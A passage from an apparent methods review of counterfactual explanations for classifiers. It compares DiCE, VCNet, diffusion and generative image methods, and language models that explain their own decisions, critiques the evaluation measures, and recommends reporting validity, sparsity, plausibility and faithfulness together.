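| UNSW-NB15 | VCNet | 34.0 of 34 | 97% | 1.59 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Diffusion | 19.5 of 34 | 100% | 0.12 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | DiCE | 3.8 of 32 | 4% | 0.74 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | VCNet | 20.2 of 32 | 97% | 1.05 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | Diffusion | 22.6 of 32 | 100% | 0.12 |
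| CIC-IDS-2017 | DiCE | 3.6 of 49 | 100% | 0.15 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | VCNet | 30.0 of 49 | 93% | 0.40 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Diffusion | 34.1 of 49 | 100% | 0.19 |

DiCE's results varied widely across the datasets. If the LOF scores use natural logarithms, its score on the first dataset corresponds to a LOF of about 900. On the third, it changed fewer than four of the 49 features, was always valid and had a slightly better LOF than the diffusion model. The diffusion model was consistently plausible but changed more than half of the features every time. VCNet, which is also generative, produced more anomalous counterfactuals than DiCE on two of the three datasets.

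Galwaduge and Samarabandu attribute DiCE's anomalous results to its "random perturbations", but they may not have run the random sampler. They took DiCE from the CARLA library, as did Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, who describe DiCE as a gradient method. The count of 33.2 changed features is also too high for the random sampler, which often picks the same feature again and would have changed only about 22 on average even after the maximum of 34 rounds. Either they ran another version, or the count includes tiny differences, such as those from rounding.

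Their averages also include counterfactuals that failed to flip the decision. Wachter's method flipped no decisions on any of the datasets, yet it has scores for sparsity and LOF. FACE, which looks for a path through dense regions, changed just one feature on UNSW-NB15, the fewest of any method, but none of its results were valid. C-CHVAE also had a validity of 0% on UNSW-NB15, although its results in CEL were near-perfect.

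### A test of DiCE's random sampler

*Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) compared DiCE's random sampler with two other versions of DiCE and with Alibi-CFRL, which trains a generative model by reinforcement learning. It measured plausibility by the distance to the nearest record, so lower scores are better. The sampler scored 1.93 on the Adult data and Alibi-CFRL scored 8.18. On German credit data, they scored 2.68 and 13.78. Taken at face value, random sampling produced much more realistic counterfactuals than a generative model.

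However, the measure is almost certainly faulty. One of the other versions, DiCE-KDTree, returns real training records, so its distance should be 0. It scored 8.000 on the Adult data and 13.000 on the German data, which are the numbers of categorical features in the two datasets. The calculation probably counted every category as a mismatch, perhaps because the methods encoded categories differently. The scores therefore can't support a conclusion about either route.

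Results on the other measures are mixed. On Adult, the sampler found at least one valid counterfactual in five attempts for 76% of people, and Alibi-CFRL did so for 97%. Alibi-CFRL was also sparser on Adult (3.1 against 5.4), but the sampler was sparser on the German data (1.8 against 2.7). The sparsity score is the number of changed categories plus the average size of the numerical changes.

The individual examples are more informative. For the most typical person in the Adult data, the sampler raised capital gains from $2,174 to as much as $75,157. For the most unusual person, a 36-year-old, one counterfactual was a 78-year-old who had dropped out of school. For the most typical person in each dataset, one of the sampler's five counterfactuals shows no change. An unchanged record can't flip the decision, and if the averages include such records, the sampler's sparsity and distance look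 better than they should.

### The choice of target class

Most tests of image methods pick one target class per image. Kareem and colleagues tried to turn 100 images into every other class, using nine neural networks across MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They counted how often a method reached each target, and how often it reached at least one target for an image:

| Method | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, any target | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, any target |
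|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| Proto | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Min-Edit (generative) | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| PIECE (generative) | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |

PIECE replaces features that would be unusual in the target class and uses an image generator to build the result. Its validity on MNIST is 79% when the method selects the target class and 27% when every target is tested. The difference comes from how similar the classes are. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Many failures were searches that ran out of time, so a longer time limit would probably raise these figures.

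Furman and colleagues tested only one pair of classes in each dataset with several classes, which also limits what CEL can show about such data.

In the same study, distances also depended on the dataset. On MNIST, the gradient search moved inputs about a third as far as the generative methods did (5.4 against roughly 15.7), but on CIFAR-10 it moved them about twice as far (32 against 16). The generative methods ran in different software on separately trained networks, which may explain part of this reversal.

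### Language models explaining their own decisions

A language model can write a counterfactual for its own decision without any search. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on tables small enough to check every possible input. In one task, the model predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, then changed the description to try to reverse its prediction. The researchers gave the new description to the model in a fresh conversation to see whether its answer changed.

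On average, 97% of these counterfactuals were valid. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, validity fell to 36% because the models usually changed too little to flip their own decision. The models found an exact nearest counterfactual in 15% of cases across the three tasks, up from 3% without the request.

The results resemble the extremes of the two routes. Without the request, OpenAI's o3 often gave the same extreme example. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. With the request, its average excess distance fell from a range of 0.16 to 0.50 to about 0.02 or less. But that average covers only valid counterfactuals, which were about 40% of the total on the income task and had mostly started close to the boundary.

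### Measures and human judgement

A counterfactual can score well on automatic measures without people finding it a good explanation. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. They compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including sparsity, distance and closeness to the training data. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets. Combining several measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

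With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Its results therefore count against using any of these measures instead of asking people, but they don't rule out a modest relationship. All the examples were valid and came from Proto, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer counterfactuals made by random perturbation or by generative sampling.

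### Which measures to report together

Every measure on its own rewards some useless or misleading answer. For the loan applicant at (−1, −1), three very simple methods would score as follows:

| What the method returns | Valid | Features changed | Distance | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own record | no | 0 of 2 | 0 | yes |
| Income raised to 1, savings kept | yes | 1 of 2 | 1 | no |
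| The average approved person, for everyone | yes | 2 of 2 | 2.45 | yes |

Only validity rules out the first answer, only plausibility the second, and only sparsity and distance count against the third. A comparison of the two routes should therefore report at least these measures together:

- **Validity for each target class**, with the number of attempts allowed and the share of people who got no counterfactual. Otherwise a method can look good by choosing easy targets or skipping hard cases.
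- **Share of features changed and distance**, with any tolerance stated. All methods should be scored on the same people, because averages over different people can reverse a ranking.
- **Two different kinds of plausibility measure**, such as a density and an outlier score, both for the target class. The method being tested should have used neither of them, and the scores of held-out real records should appear alongside.
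- **Agreement with a second classifier**, preferably averaged over several, to expose changes that exploit one model's quirks. A low score isn't always a fault, since a counterfactual may be revealing a real quirk of the classifier.
- **Redundant changes or unfaithfulness**, because a counterfactual can do well on everything else and still include changes that the classifier ignores, like the extra savings in (1, 1).
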